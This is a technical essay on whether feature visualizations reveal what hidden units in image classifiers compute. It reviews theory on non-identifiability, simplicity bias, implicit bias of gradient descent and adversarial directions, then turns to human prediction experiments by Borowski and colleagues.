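So far f has been an output that training compares with labels. Researchers mostly use feature visualization on hidden units, which are in the layers between the image and the output and have no labels. A hidden unit affects the loss only through the outputs that later layers compute from it, so even knowing the best possible outputs exactly may not determine what the unit computes.

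This problem already arises one step before the output. A classifier usually computes a score for each class, then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentiated scores. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that number differs between images. One could therefore add a large enough number to all the scores at one arbitrary image, and nothing elsewhere, so that every score has its maximum at that image while the probabilities stay the same. Visualizations of the last layer usually target these scores rather than the probabilities.

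One layer further back, units can also mix. Suppose that the last hidden layer has a unit h₁ that responds to fur and a unit h₂ that responds to wheels, and that a class score includes w₁h₁ + w₂h₂. Replace h₁ with a unit that computes h₁ + h₂. The score stays the same if the weight on h₂ changes from w₂ to w₂ − w₁:

w₁(h₁ + h₂) + (w₂ − w₁)h₂ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂

The outputs are identical for every possible image, natural or not, so any loss computed from the outputs is the same for both versions. But the first unit now responds to fur and to wheels, much as a unit that Olah and colleagues found in a real network responds to cats, foxes and car bodies.

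This freedom has a limit. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates a known theorem about models that, like most classifiers, compute their scores as weighted sums of the last hidden layer. If two such models give the same probabilities for every input, their last hidden layers are the same up to an invertible linear map, provided the layers satisfy a condition that rules out unused dimensions. The outputs can therefore determine the layer up to such a map, which leaves open which mixture each unit computes.

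Even this weaker result needs the probabilities to match exactly. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can both come arbitrarily close to zero loss even when no linear map relates their hidden layers. Their second model rearranges the clusters of images in the hidden layer, along with the vectors that represent the classes. As the class vectors get longer, both models assign nearly all the probability to the correct class for every image, so both losses approach zero while the arrangements stay different. They also found substantially dissimilar hidden layers in some networks that performed about equally well on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Those networks were produced by training, so they are better evidence about practice than the mathematical construction.

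Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, reach a more encouraging result by assuming more about the data. In their model, a few underlying factors, such as colour and position, determine each image. The factors form a point z on a sphere. The points for each class are scattered around a central point, and a generator turns each z into a different image. They prove that if a classifier reaches the exact minimum of the expected loss, its last hidden layer recovers the factors up to a linear transformation. On ImageNet photographs, they found that linear readouts could recover stand-ins for such factors from trained networks.

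If that model were right, visualizations could be very informative. Each unit in the layer would be a weighted sum of the factors, a · z. Among the images the generator can produce, the unit would activate most where z points in the same direction as a, and its activation on any other would be that maximum multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two images' factor vectors. One picture would be enough to describe the unit's response to these images, even if the unit mixes several factors, as long as the search stayed within them and the viewer could read the factors off the picture. An unrestricted search does not reliably meet either condition, and the theorem does not constrain the unit's activation on images the generator cannot produce.

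The two results differ mainly in what they assume about labels. Reizinger and colleagues assume that any image could belong to any class with some probability, so the loss has an exact minimum that determines the hidden layer. Nielsen and colleagues' result about near-zero loss assumes one label per image, so the loss can approach zero without reaching it, and very different hidden layers can bring it equally close to zero. Datasets like ImageNet, with one label per photograph, look more like the second case.

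Nielsen and colleagues found in experiments on synthetic data that wider networks learned more similar hidden layers, and suggested that larger models' inductive biases may be responsible. The layers were again similar only up to a linear map, so the result does not show that individual units match. Because the loss alone permits such different layers, any further regularity that makes a unit's maximum informative has to come from the architecture, the initial weights or the optimiser.

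## From the worst case to the typical trained network

To study typical networks instead of the worst case, we can replace the class of functions with a distribution that gives the probability of training arriving at each function. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) define such a distribution in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They train a network from random initial weights on a dataset S until it labels every training example correctly. P(f | S) is the probability that the network then computes the function f. To get a distribution over hidden units, we can also pick a unit at random from a chosen layer.

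### How much a picture improves a prediction

Let V be the visualization of a unit and K everything the user already knows, such as the architecture and the training data. If we score predictions by squared error, the best prediction is always the mean. Before seeing V, the user should predict E[f(x) | K], and the expected squared error is the variance of f(x) given K. After seeing V, they should predict E[f(x) | V, K], and the expected error is whatever variance remains on average. The informativeness of the visualization at x is the drop:

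I(x) = Var(f(x) | K) − E[Var(f(x) | V, K) | K] = Var(E[f(x) | V, K] | K)

The second equality is the law of total variance. It means that visualizations are informative about x to the extent that different visualizations lead to different predictions at x.

Suppose that the activation at x is always 0 or 1, and that training produces units with two possible peaks, A and B, equally often. The activation at x is 1 for 95% of the units that peak at A and 5% of those that peak at B. Without the visualization, the best prediction is 0.5, with an expected squared error of 0.25. With it, the best prediction is 0.95 for a unit that peaks at A and 0.05 for one that peaks at B, and the error falls by 81%, to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475.

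The worst-case result still holds here. Some units that peak at A have an activation of 1 at x and others have an activation of 0, so no decoder can guarantee an error below 0.5 at x. But the visualization is very useful, because one of these two kinds of unit is much rarer than the other.

I(x) is what an ideal decoder would gain, and a person may gain less or even lose. Someone who read the pictures backwards, predicting 0.05 for A and 0.95 for B, would have an expected squared error of 0.8575, far worse than with no picture. So if people gain nothing from visualizations in an experiment, the pictures may contain information that people cannot use.

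The value of I(x) also depends heavily on K. If K includes the name of the class that an output unit represents, and we can already tell from that name whether the peak is A or B, then I(x) is zero. If K includes the top nine natural exemplars, I(x) measures only what the synthetic image adds to them. Percentages would be fairer than raw drops for comparing trained networks with untrained ones, because the activations of trained and random units may vary by different amounts. We also have to choose which images x to average over, and photographs are the obvious choice.

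### Bad twins and how often they occur

Geirhos and colleagues discuss the average case in two appendices. They argue that their counterexamples are very simple functions, not convoluted ones that gradient descent would never learn, and that each belongs to a rich family of similar functions. But they accept that training may produce these functions more or less often, perhaps depending on the data. They write that finding out how often would seemingly require a refined understanding of which models gradient descent learns from realistic data, which would resolve some very large open problems in learning theory. They leave extending their negative results to this setting as an open problem.

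A proof may well need such a theory, but we can make an estimate without one. We can train many networks, visualise their units, and count how often a decoder's predictions fail. The theorems provide no such estimate, though this one would apply only to networks like those in the sample.

The other appendix addresses an apparent conflict between the theorems and experiments on people. In 2021 Judy Borowski and colleagues showed participants a unit's visualizations and asked which of two photographs strongly activated the unit. Participants did better than chance, but the task was easier than predicting the activation of a random photograph, because one photograph in each pair had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because two functions can have the same visualization, and a decoder can be right about one and wrong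 about the other. They call this "no free lunch" in spirit, and argue that an observer who does significantly better than chance in one case will do significantly worse than chance in the other.

Such functions do exist, and a stronger result holds than Theorem 2, which guarantees only a single image on the wrong side of the midpoint. A large enough network can match any finite list of values. So for any finite set of photographs that excludes the unit's two extremes, some network has the same visualization as f but mirrors f's activation about the midpoint on every photograph in the set. A decoder that picks the correct side for 80% of these photographs under f is correct for only 20% under the mirrored unit.

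But the decoder pays this price only as often as mirrored units occur. Suppose that a share q of units resemble f and the rest are mirrored. The decoder's average accuracy is then

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

which is 50% if q is one half and 77% if q is 95%. The classical no-free-lunch theorem gives equal weight to all functions, so each function is exactly as common as its mirror image and q is one half. Nothing in the proof by Geirhos and colleagues implies that trained units are split so evenly. The existence of a bad twin tells us nothing about its frequency.

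If viewers in the experiments on people beat chance on average over units that nobody picked for the result, then q must be above one half in this simple model. Their success is therefore modest evidence that training favours units that people can predict. We can't yet attribute that success to the pictures, since people also beat chance without them.

Geirhos and colleagues also say they know of no way for an observer to tell in advance which kind of unit they are looking at. Even if q is high, someone who relies on one particular unit may be looking at an exception. Anyone who suspects that the network's maker wants to mislead them also should not use an average taken from honest networks. A known failure rate of 5% would still be acceptable for exploring an ordinary network.

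### Simple functions are much more common

Most of what researchers know about the distribution P(f | S) concerns simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to fit data with simple functions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) looked for this bias in a small network. The network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs, and one binary output. With 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, there are 2^128 possible functions (about 3.4 × 10^38), and the authors checked that the network could express almost all of them. They then drew random weights up to 10^10 times and counted how often each function came up.

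Some functions came up repeatedly in the 10^10 draws, which would almost certainly not have happened if all functions were equally likely. The probability of the r-th most common function closely followed the formula 1/(r ln N), where N is the number of possible functions. By this formula, the most common function should appear about once in 89 draws. The formula also implies that probabilities vary by 39 orders of magnitude across the whole ranking, but this is an extrapolation, since 10^10 draws can directly reveal only about ten.

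The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote out each function's outputs as a string and measured how well a standard compression algorithm could shorten it. All the high-probability functions compressed well. This agrees with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) approximates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound prevents complex functions from being common, but it does not stop a particular simple function from being rare. In a larger test, the authors sampled 250 random settings of a four-layer convolutional network and looked at how each one labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The more probable labellings were again the simpler ones.

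Those networks were untrained. Mingard and colleagues tested whether trained networks keep the bias, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs to separate even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images, and repeated this a million times from different starting weights. They counted two trained networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images, which leaves 2^100 (about 10^30) functions that fit the training data perfectly. A few tens of these functions accounted for 90% of the training runs.

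This concentration is very strong, but it has limited relevance to visualizations. The trained networks agreed on most labels because they misclassified only 1.88% of test images on average, and they tended to make mistakes on the same few difficult images. The method compares only labels on ordinary images. It would count the previous section's functions A and B as one function because they agree on every natural image, even though their maxima are at opposite ends. It also doesn't examine hidden units.

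*Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) is more relevant to feature visualization because it measures complexity over the whole input space. The researchers gave networks random weights, evaluated each one on a regular grid of inputs, and broke the result down into waves of different frequencies. A slowly varying function consists mainly of low frequencies, and virtually all the random ReLU networks were simple in this sense, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. A network's complexity before training also correlated strongly with its complexity after training. Most of these experiments used small networks, many with only two inputs, so the results may not apply to a channel in an image classifier.

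A preference for simple functions is useful only if the right function is simple. Teney and colleagues trained a ReLU network on a task based on remainders after division. Even on the harder versions, it could learn the training examples perfectly, but it failed on new ones. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked which real tasks the bias suits. They had an algorithm design the activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit applies, to maximise accuracy on unseen data. On four standard image classification datasets, the designed functions hardly improved on ReLUs. When the network had to output the class as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, the designed functions were clearly better and led to more complex solutions. The same was true on many tabular datasets.

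The image classification results are encouraging because researchers mostly use feature visualization on image classifiers. But in the same experiments, the search sometimes found wave-like activation functions that look nothing like ReLUs and classify images about as well, so good accuracy doesn't require the particular bias that ReLUs provide. The authors also measured complexity only along straight lines between training images, which is weak evidence about a maximum that the optimiser reaches from noise.

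### Does the bias come from training?

*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a short survey, describes the common belief that gradient-based training is itself biased towards solutions that generalise well. People believe this because networks generalise well even without an explicit penalty on complexity. The alternative explanation is that the architecture makes simple functions so common among all possible weight settings that almost any search would find one.

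Mingard and colleagues compared the two explanations by estimating two distributions of functions. One was the distribution that gradient descent produces, and the other was what would result from drawing weights at random and keeping only the networks that fit the training data. They estimated the second with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that random networks approach as their layers get wider. The two distributions matched closely. In the MNIST experiment, 913 functions appeared in both samples and made up 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random draws. The average error was 1.61% for the random draws, slightly lower than for gradient descent. They concluded that gradient descent is not the main source of the bias, though they found smaller differences that depended on the optimiser and its settings.

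Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, first showed that gradient descent can reach solutions that generalize badly. With a "poisoned" loss, it fitted 11 training examples but failed on five test examples. Ordinary training didn't lead to such solutions. They then trained networks without gradients. One method guessed all the weights at random until a guess classified every training example correctly. Its test accuracy was comparable to gradient descent's, but they compared the two only on small training sets, because guessing soon becomes infeasible as examples are added.

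The poisoned loss is a helpful parallel to the bad twins because it shows that a bad function can fit the data and be found by gradient descent, yet hardly ever appear in ordinary training. The parallel is incomplete because Chiang and colleagues judged functions by test accuracy, and a unit can have a misleading visualization even in a perfectly accurate network.

Teney and colleagues repeated the guessing experiment with a different loss and got the same result, but they could not reproduce it with an architecture they had built to have no preference for low frequencies. With random weights, that network computes something like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but it is practically useless. This is good evidence that the architecture matters a great deal, and that random guessing works only if most of the possible guesses are simple functions. Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues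 (2025) note in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that it remains an open question whether random guessing would work for wide and deep networks.

If the architecture supplies most of the simplicity, an untrained copy of the network has it too, so simplicity alone can't explain why a visualization would be more informative for the trained network. Training clearly also selects among simple functions, keeping only those that fit the labels. The path that gradient descent takes through the weights may have a further effect. Either could connect a unit's peak to its activations on photographs, but evidence of simplicity bias doesn't show that it does.

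### What simplicity can and cannot settle

A bias towards simple functions helps against some of the counterexamples. The spike h₁ and the notch h₂, which forced a mean error of at least 0.45 on every decoder, change steeply over a very short distance. Such changes require high frequencies, which random ReLU networks rarely have. If trained units resemble these networks in this respect, pairs like h₁ and h₂ should be rare.

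The two ramps are another matter, because they are equally simple. Swapping black and white and turning the graph upside down converts one into the other:

f₁(x) = 1 − f₂(1 − x)

These operations don't change the number of bends, the steepest slope or the strength of any frequency above zero. A random network is also equally likely to produce either ramp, provided that its input and output are centred on zero and each weight is as likely to be positive as negative. Reversing the signs of the first layer's weights swaps black and white, reversing those of the last layer turns the graph upside down, and the new weights are exactly as probable as the old ones. Therefore only the data or the optimiser, not the architecture, can favour one ramp.

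Yet the visualization can be informative on average even if training never favours either ramp. Suppose that the units are the two ramps and their upside-down versions, 1 − f₁ and 1 − f₂, all equally likely. The visualization shows whether the unit has its maximum at 0.8 or at 0.2, but not which of the two remaining functions it is. The expected squared errors are:

| x | Without the visualization | With it | Drop, I(x) |
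|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.139 | 0.111 | 0.028 |
| 0.7 | 0.139 | 0.028 | 0.111 |
| 0.8 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |

If x is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the visualization reduces the average error from 0.20 to 0.05, even for the functions used to prove that it can guarantee nothing. The benefit is greatest near the two extremes and disappears halfway between them. This is worrying for real networks, because photographs may be far from a unit's synthetic maximum.

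A stronger preference for simplicity might favour a third function, which rises steadily from 0 at x = 0.2 to 1 at x = 0.8 and is half as steep as the ramps. If 90% of the units with a given visualization have this shape and the rest are split evenly between the two ramps, the error at x = 0.5 falls to 0.025. But if the upside-down units follow the same pattern, a user who knows these proportions can predict 0.5 there without seeing the visualization. The preference for simplicity makes the units easier to predict, but the visualization still adds no information at that point.

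A visualization can be informative only if the bias towards simplicity leaves some uncertainty that the picture can resolve. This might be the case in an experiment by Teney and colleagues, who trained networks on images of digits with a coloured band alongside. The correct output depended equally on the digit and the colour, so either was enough to fit the data. Networks with a strong bias towards simplicity relied on the colour, while some with a more moderate bias learned more about the digit. Someone who knew only the training data could not tell which feature a network used, but a visualization dominated by the band or by strokes of a digit might reveal it. However, anyone who also knew how strongly the architecture favours simple functions could guess the feature without the visualization.

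Complexity is a crude description of a function. Teney and colleagues found that different activation functions produced distinctive patterns in random networks that none of their complexity measures captured. On the remainder task, some activation functions failed even after they tuned the functions' complexity. Where a unit's maximum lies relative to its responses to photographs may also depend on details that these measures miss.

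## How gradient descent shapes the input a unit prefers

A unit's preferred input is the input of a given length that activates it most. In the first layer, the update rule of gradient descent determines exactly what training can add to this input. A bias towards simplicity is less specific and doesn't determine where a trained unit's maximum lies.

### What an update can change

A linear unit computes f(x) = w · x, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. Suppose the loss on a training input x with target y is ½(w · x − y)². One step of gradient descent with step size η then changes the weights to

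w − η(w · x − y)x

The expression in brackets is a single number, so the change in the weights is a multiple of the training input. After any number of steps, the final weights are the initial weights plus a weighted sum of training inputs. Because the preferred input is proportional to the weights, the picture of the trained unit is the picture of the untrained unit plus a weighted sum of training inputs, apart from its overall intensity.

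Training also does not change any part of the initial weight vector that is orthogonal to every training input (multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results gives zero). In the simplest case, a pixel is 0 in every training image, so its weight keeps its initial value.

In a two-pixel example, pixel values are measured as differences from grey, so they can be negative. The training inputs are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with targets 1 and −1, and the initial weights are (0, 2). Training moves the first weight to 1 and leaves the second at 2. The preferred input of length 1 is then (1, 2)/√5, or about (0.45, 0.89). The second pixel has the larger value, even though it is 0 in both training inputs.

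Many other weights fit these data, because the second weight can have any value. Training ends at (1, 2) because that is the solution closest to the starting point. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, note that gradient methods behave this way on linear least-squares problems in general. If both weights start at zero, training ends at (1, 0), and the preferred input contains only the pixel that matters.

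Weight decay, a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² added to the loss, leads to the same preferred input from any starting point if training runs long enough. Each step multiplies the second weight by 1 − ηλ, and the data contribute no gradient to offset this shrinkage. With η and λ both at 0.1, the second weight falls from 2 to 0.73 after 100 steps and to less than 0.0001 after 1,000. The first weight settles at 0.95 instead of 1. The preferred input is therefore (0.79, 0.61) after 100 steps and practically (1, 0) after 1,000.

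The leftover part doesn't cause errors in a decoder that uses the picture as a set of weights, because the decoder still ranks new inputs exactly as the unit does. But someone looking at the picture would probably conclude that the second pixel matters most. In an image with thousands of pixels, the leftover part consists of random values and looks like static.

A large collection of photographs may use every direction at least slightly, but weights along the barely used directions can stay close to their initial values for a long time. If we add a third training input, (0, 0.01), with target 0, only the weights (1, 0) fit the data. With a step size of 0.1 and no weight decay, however, each step shrinks the second weight by one part in 100,000, so it is still 1.81 after 10,000 steps. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so the barely used directions are mostly fine-grained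 patterns. Leftover initial weights may therefore contribute to the static that plain activation maximisation produces, though we can't tell how much from this argument alone.

The argument also depends on the optimiser. Stochastic gradient descent only adds multiples of training inputs to the weights. Adam rescales the update of each weight separately, so its updates are generally not combinations of training inputs.

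### Classification and the maximum margin

With a classification loss, the initial weights matter less and less as training continues, even without weight decay. Suppose the same unit is trained to separate (1, 0) from (−1, 0) with the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y f(x))), where the label y is 1 or −1. This loss keeps falling as the first weight grows, so that weight increases without limit while the second stays at 2. The preferred input approaches (1, 0), but very slowly. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight takes about 110,000 steps to reach 10, where the preferred input is (0.98, 0.20), and about 2.4 billion steps to reach 20.

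Lyu and Li proved a version of this for neural networks. The margin of a training input is y f(x), which is positive when the network classifies the input correctly, and the margin of the network is the smallest of these values. Scaling up the weights can inflate the network's margin, so they divide it by a power of the norm of all the weights. This normalization requires a homogeneous network, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks without bias terms are homogeneous, and their L is the number of layers.

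Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training input correctly, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. In the limit, the direction of the weight vector satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖², subject to y f(x) ≥ 1 for every training input

θ stands for all the weights. The solution has the smallest weights among the networks that classify every training input with a margin of at least 1. A deep network can satisfy the conditions without having the largest possible margin, so the conditions do not guarantee the best solution.

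Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, write out what these conditions imply for a hidden unit j in a two-layer ReLU network:

w_j = v_j · (sum of λᵢ yᵢ xᵢ over the training inputs xᵢ that activate unit j)

Here v_j is the unit's output weight. The coefficient λᵢ is never negative, and it is zero for training inputs whose margin is above the minimum. (Inputs exactly at the unit's threshold may enter with a reduced coefficient.) The formula does not contain the initial weights. If a unit raises the output, its preferred input is a weighted sum of the training inputs that activate it, with those of the positive class added and those of the negative class subtracted.

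This formula gives feature visualization strong theoretical support, because a maximum that consists of the inputs on which the unit is active should reveal something about its activations on similar inputs. But the formula describes training that continues forever. When Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits at a constant step size, the normalised margin had reached about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data and was still growing slowly. Increasing the step size as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012 in the same number of passes. An ordinary training run may stop long before the initial weights become negligible.

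### Units that no training input activates

A ReLU unit can also be inactive on the whole training set. Its gradient is then zero on every training input, so without weight decay it keeps its initial weights forever. The consequences for a visualization can be worse than some added static. Consider a network with the output

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(3x₂ − x₁ − 1.5)

and training inputs with x₂ = 0 and x₁ between −1 and 1. The second term is zero on all of them, so the output never falls as x₁ increases. But among all inputs of length 1, the output is highest at about (−0.32, 0.95), where only the second term is active. There it reaches 1.66, compared with 1 at (1, 0). The first pixel of the preferred input even has the wrong sign, and a person would conclude that raising x₁ lowers the output.

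Weight decay removes this problem, because it shrinks the second unit's weights and nothing in the data counteracts it. In *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) prove a more general result about two-layer networks. They let the number of hidden units grow without limit and train with squared loss, weight decay and a little random noise in every update. As the noise goes to zero, the weights and biases of the hidden units line up along a finite number of directions. Units that share a direction act as one, so the network behaves as if it were narrow. They call this effective width collapse.

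The number of directions is at most 2P − 1, where P is the number of ways a flat boundary can split the training inputs into two groups. Nine points in a plane, with no three on a line, can be split in 37 ways, so they allow at most 73 directions. Liang and colleagues trained 1,000 hidden units on nine two-dimensional points, using weight decay but no added noise. After two million steps, the weights that had not shrunk to nearly zero formed clusters no more than about 0.045 degrees wide.

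The bound is too large to be useful for images, since it exceeds 2^150,528 for a million colour images of 224 by 224 pixels in general position. Liang and colleagues also prove a more relevant theorem, that every effective unit, meaning every direction that survives, activates at least one training input. This excludes the second term in the example above. They also prove that no two effective units have the same pattern of positive, zero and negative values on the training inputs before the ReLU, so each surviving direction divides the data differently.

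One of their results applies to the inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with targets 1 and −1. Under their assumptions, the learned function can bend only where x₁ is 1 or −1. None of the surviving hidden units depends on the second pixel, so their preferred inputs lie along the first pixel. This is true whatever the initial weights were, because the noise and the weight decay together remove the effect of those weights.

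The theorem is modestly encouraging for visualizations. A unit satisfies it even if only one training image in a million activates the unit, and the input that activates the unit most can still be far from that image.

### A blend of many inputs

Frei and colleagues show that the maximum margin has a drawback. Their data consist of k clusters in d dimensions, each labelled 1 or −1. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal. They prove that, given at least about k ln²(d) training inputs and some mild further conditions, any two-layer ReLU network satisfying the maximum-margin conditions classifies new inputs well, however many hidden units it has.

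They also build a network by hand that classifies the data equally well. It has one hidden unit per cluster, active only on that cluster. This network is ideal for feature visualization because each hidden unit's preferred input is the centre of its cluster.

Frei and colleagues prove that gradient descent instead finds networks in which a small change to the input can reverse the classification. If each label has a fixed share of the clusters, the change has a length of order √(d/k), whereas the hand-built network withstands changes of order √d. With k = 100 clusters, the change is about ten times smaller, ignoring constants. Its direction is the sum of the positive cluster centres minus the sum of the negative ones. The same direction works for nearly every input and for every network that satisfies the conditions.

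The theorem concerns the network's output, but in a special case the same conditions also determine the hidden units. Suppose the centres are exactly orthogonal and each cluster is a single point. If a unit raises the output, its bias equals the sum of the coefficients in its blend, and the conditions force this sum to be positive. Since the centres are orthogonal, a positive bias is enough to activate the unit on every positive cluster, so every positive cluster enters the blend. The remaining conditions imply that they all enter with equal weight. Frei and colleagues do not state this result, but it follows from their formulas.

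With 10,000 dimensions and 100 clusters, half of them positive, each such unit's preferred input is essentially a sum of fifty cluster centres. Its cosine similarity with any one of them is only about 0.14. When scaled to the length of a cluster centre, it activates the unit about seven times as strongly as any training input does.

The overlay is accurate, because the unit responds equally to all fifty clusters. A mechanical decoder could use it well, but a person would have to recognise fifty superimposed images. Someone who already knew the training data and labels would learn from it only whether the unit raises or lowers the output. In the hand-built network, the same person would learn which of the 100 clusters the unit detects. Here the bias that helps the network generalise makes its visualizations less informative.

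Searching for the input with the highest output runs into a similar problem. The direction that reverses classifications adds a little of every positive cluster and removes a little of every negative one, so moving along it leads away from all the clusters. The theorem does not show where the maximum is, but it gives good reason to expect it somewhere between natural inputs. Starting training with zero weights would not help, because the blend comes from the data, not the initial weights.

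### Directions outside the data

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies the leftover weights in a two-layer ReLU network whose first layer is trained and whose second layer stays at its initial values. The training inputs lie in a linear subspace of the d-dimensional input space, and ℓ dimensions are orthogonal to it. As with the linear unit, every update to a hidden unit's weights is a multiple of a training input, so the part of the weights orthogonal to the subspace never changes.

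One of the paper's experiments projects MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, onto a 32-dimensional subspace. Under the standard initialisation in the paper's theory, the leftover part of a hidden unit's weight vector, outside that subspace, would have a length of about 0.98, and the part inside it would start at about 0.20. Training would have to make the inside part almost five times as long before it made up half of the preferred input's squared length.

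The leftovers of all the hidden units also affect the output. At any input in the data subspace, Melamed and colleagues prove, the slope of the output in the orthogonal directions is very probably at least

√(½ · (k/m) · (ℓ/d))

where k now stands for the number of hidden units active on that input, out of m. If half the units are active in the MNIST example, the slope is at least 0.49. While that slope persisted, moving the input a distance of about 2 would change the output by 1. The theory mostly considers inputs with a length of about √d, which is 28 here.

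Gradient ascent on the output therefore leaves the data subspace at its first step, even if it starts from a training image. The further it goes, the more its path depends on the network's random initial weights. Different hidden units may also become active along the way, and the final image then reflects weights that have little effect on the network's response to natural inputs.

Even where the slope is steep, a small change may not reverse the classification, because the slope may soon flatten out. Melamed and colleagues prove separately that a small change can reverse it, but only when ℓ is at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d). Even if almost every direction in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels were orthogonal to the data, this condition would allow only about 200 hidden units. The length of the change is proportional to the output at the original input, so the network becomes less sensitive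 as training pushes its outputs higher. This makes the result consistent with the maximum-margin limit, where the leftover weights become negligible relative to the rest.

The two remedies from the linear example, smaller initial weights and weight decay, work here too. If the initial weights have a standard deviation of about 1/d instead of 1/√d, the orthogonal slope is at most 1/√d, and by the same rough calculation a change would have to be about as large as the input to matter. Weight decay multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ at each step. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, halving them takes about 69,000 steps.

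Melamed and colleagues also tested smaller initial weights in three-layer networks, using the projected MNIST images and points from a 28-dimensional sphere. Changes orthogonal to the data subspace then had to be larger to reverse a classification, while the size of the change needed within the subspace stayed almost the same. This would be expected if smaller initial weights remove the static left over from initialization but don't affect the blending of training inputs. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately perturbed images to the training data, acts more directly on the network's sensitivity.

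### From two layers to image networks

The theorems cover quite different situations:

| Work | Network | Training data | Training | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and Li | Homogeneous, any depth | Any that the network classifies perfectly | Exponential-type loss, without end; infinitely small steps for ReLU | All weights together |
| Liang and colleagues | Two layers, infinitely wide | Any finite set of distinct inputs | Squared loss, weight decay, vanishing noise | Hidden units and output |
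| Frei and colleagues | Two layers, any width | Nearly orthogonal clusters | Logistic or exponential loss, infinitely small steps, without end | Output |
| Melamed and colleagues | Two layers, only the first trained | A flat subspace | Logistic loss, ordinary steps | Output and leftover hidden weights |

None of these results covers a deep convolutional network trained on photographs for a realistic length of time. Melamed and colleagues point out that 153 dimensions capture 95% of the variance of MNIST, and 216 capture the same share for CIFAR-10. The images are therefore close to a flat subspace but not exactly in one, and whether the result extends to curved sets of images is an open problem. ImageNet has more training images than a 224 by 224 colour image has values, so its images could span the whole input space. A convolutional unit in the first layer has even fewer directions in which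 its initial weights could stay unchanged by training. If it covers 7 by 7 pixels, it has only 147 weights, and a million photographs contain a huge variety of such patches.

For a unit in a deeper layer, the updates are combinations of the previous layer's activations, not of images. Its weights can be a sensible blend of activations that photographs produce, while a synthetic image activates the previous layer in a combination that no photograph does. For example, suppose that in the earlier unit, which computes h₁ + h₂, h₁ responds to fur and h₂ to wheels, both range from 0 to 1, and no training photograph activates both. The visualization would show fur and wheels together, and a person might well think that the unit requires both. A different unit, ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1.5), would require both and have its maximum at the same image. On a photograph of a dog with h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, the first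 unit's activation is 1 and the second's is 0.

Although the picture fits both units, we can use what we know about training to judge which is more likely. No training photograph activates the second unit, so the data never update its weights, and weight decay shrinks them towards zero. Liang and colleagues' theorem does not extend to deep networks, but this reasoning does not depend on depth. If the network trained for a long time with weight decay, and fur and wheels never appear together in the training set, we can reasonably predict that the unit responds to either one.

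## How well trained units can be predicted from visualizations

If training makes visualizations informative, people who see them should be able to predict how a unit responds to new photographs. Several groups have tested this on units from ordinary trained networks. They mostly picked the units at random, so the results describe typical units rather than the worst possible ones. The main experiments with people appeared between 2020 and 2023 and used networks that are now old.

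### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first of these experiments in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Geirhos and colleagues later interpreted it as a case of "no free lunch". The experiment used GoogLeNet, and each unit was a whole channel, averaged over all positions.

One side of the screen showed nine reference images that strongly activate the unit, and the other side showed nine that activate it least. Two ImageNet photographs appeared between them, one from each end of the unit's range of activations. Participants had to pick the photograph that activates the unit more, and then learned whether they were right. The reference images were synthetic in some trials and natural exemplars in others, and some trials had no reference images.

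Ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic images and 92% with natural ones. They were also more confident with natural images, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A second experiment, with 23 people, varied how many reference images they saw. When they saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy was 64% for synthetic images (65% in the abstract) and 73% for natural ones. With the full set of eighteen, accuracy was 72% for synthetic images and 91% for natural ones. The natural score was close to the earlier result, but the synthetic score was ten points lower, so the often-quoted 82% is probably somewhat high.

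Borowski and colleagues compared how well people could predict randomly chosen units and hand-picked ones, most of which Olah and colleagues had singled out as easy to interpret. They did this because people who distrust feature visualization often suspect that researchers publish only the clearest pictures. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not significant. With ten participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect, though probably not a large one. Experts on convolutional networks did no better than lay people.

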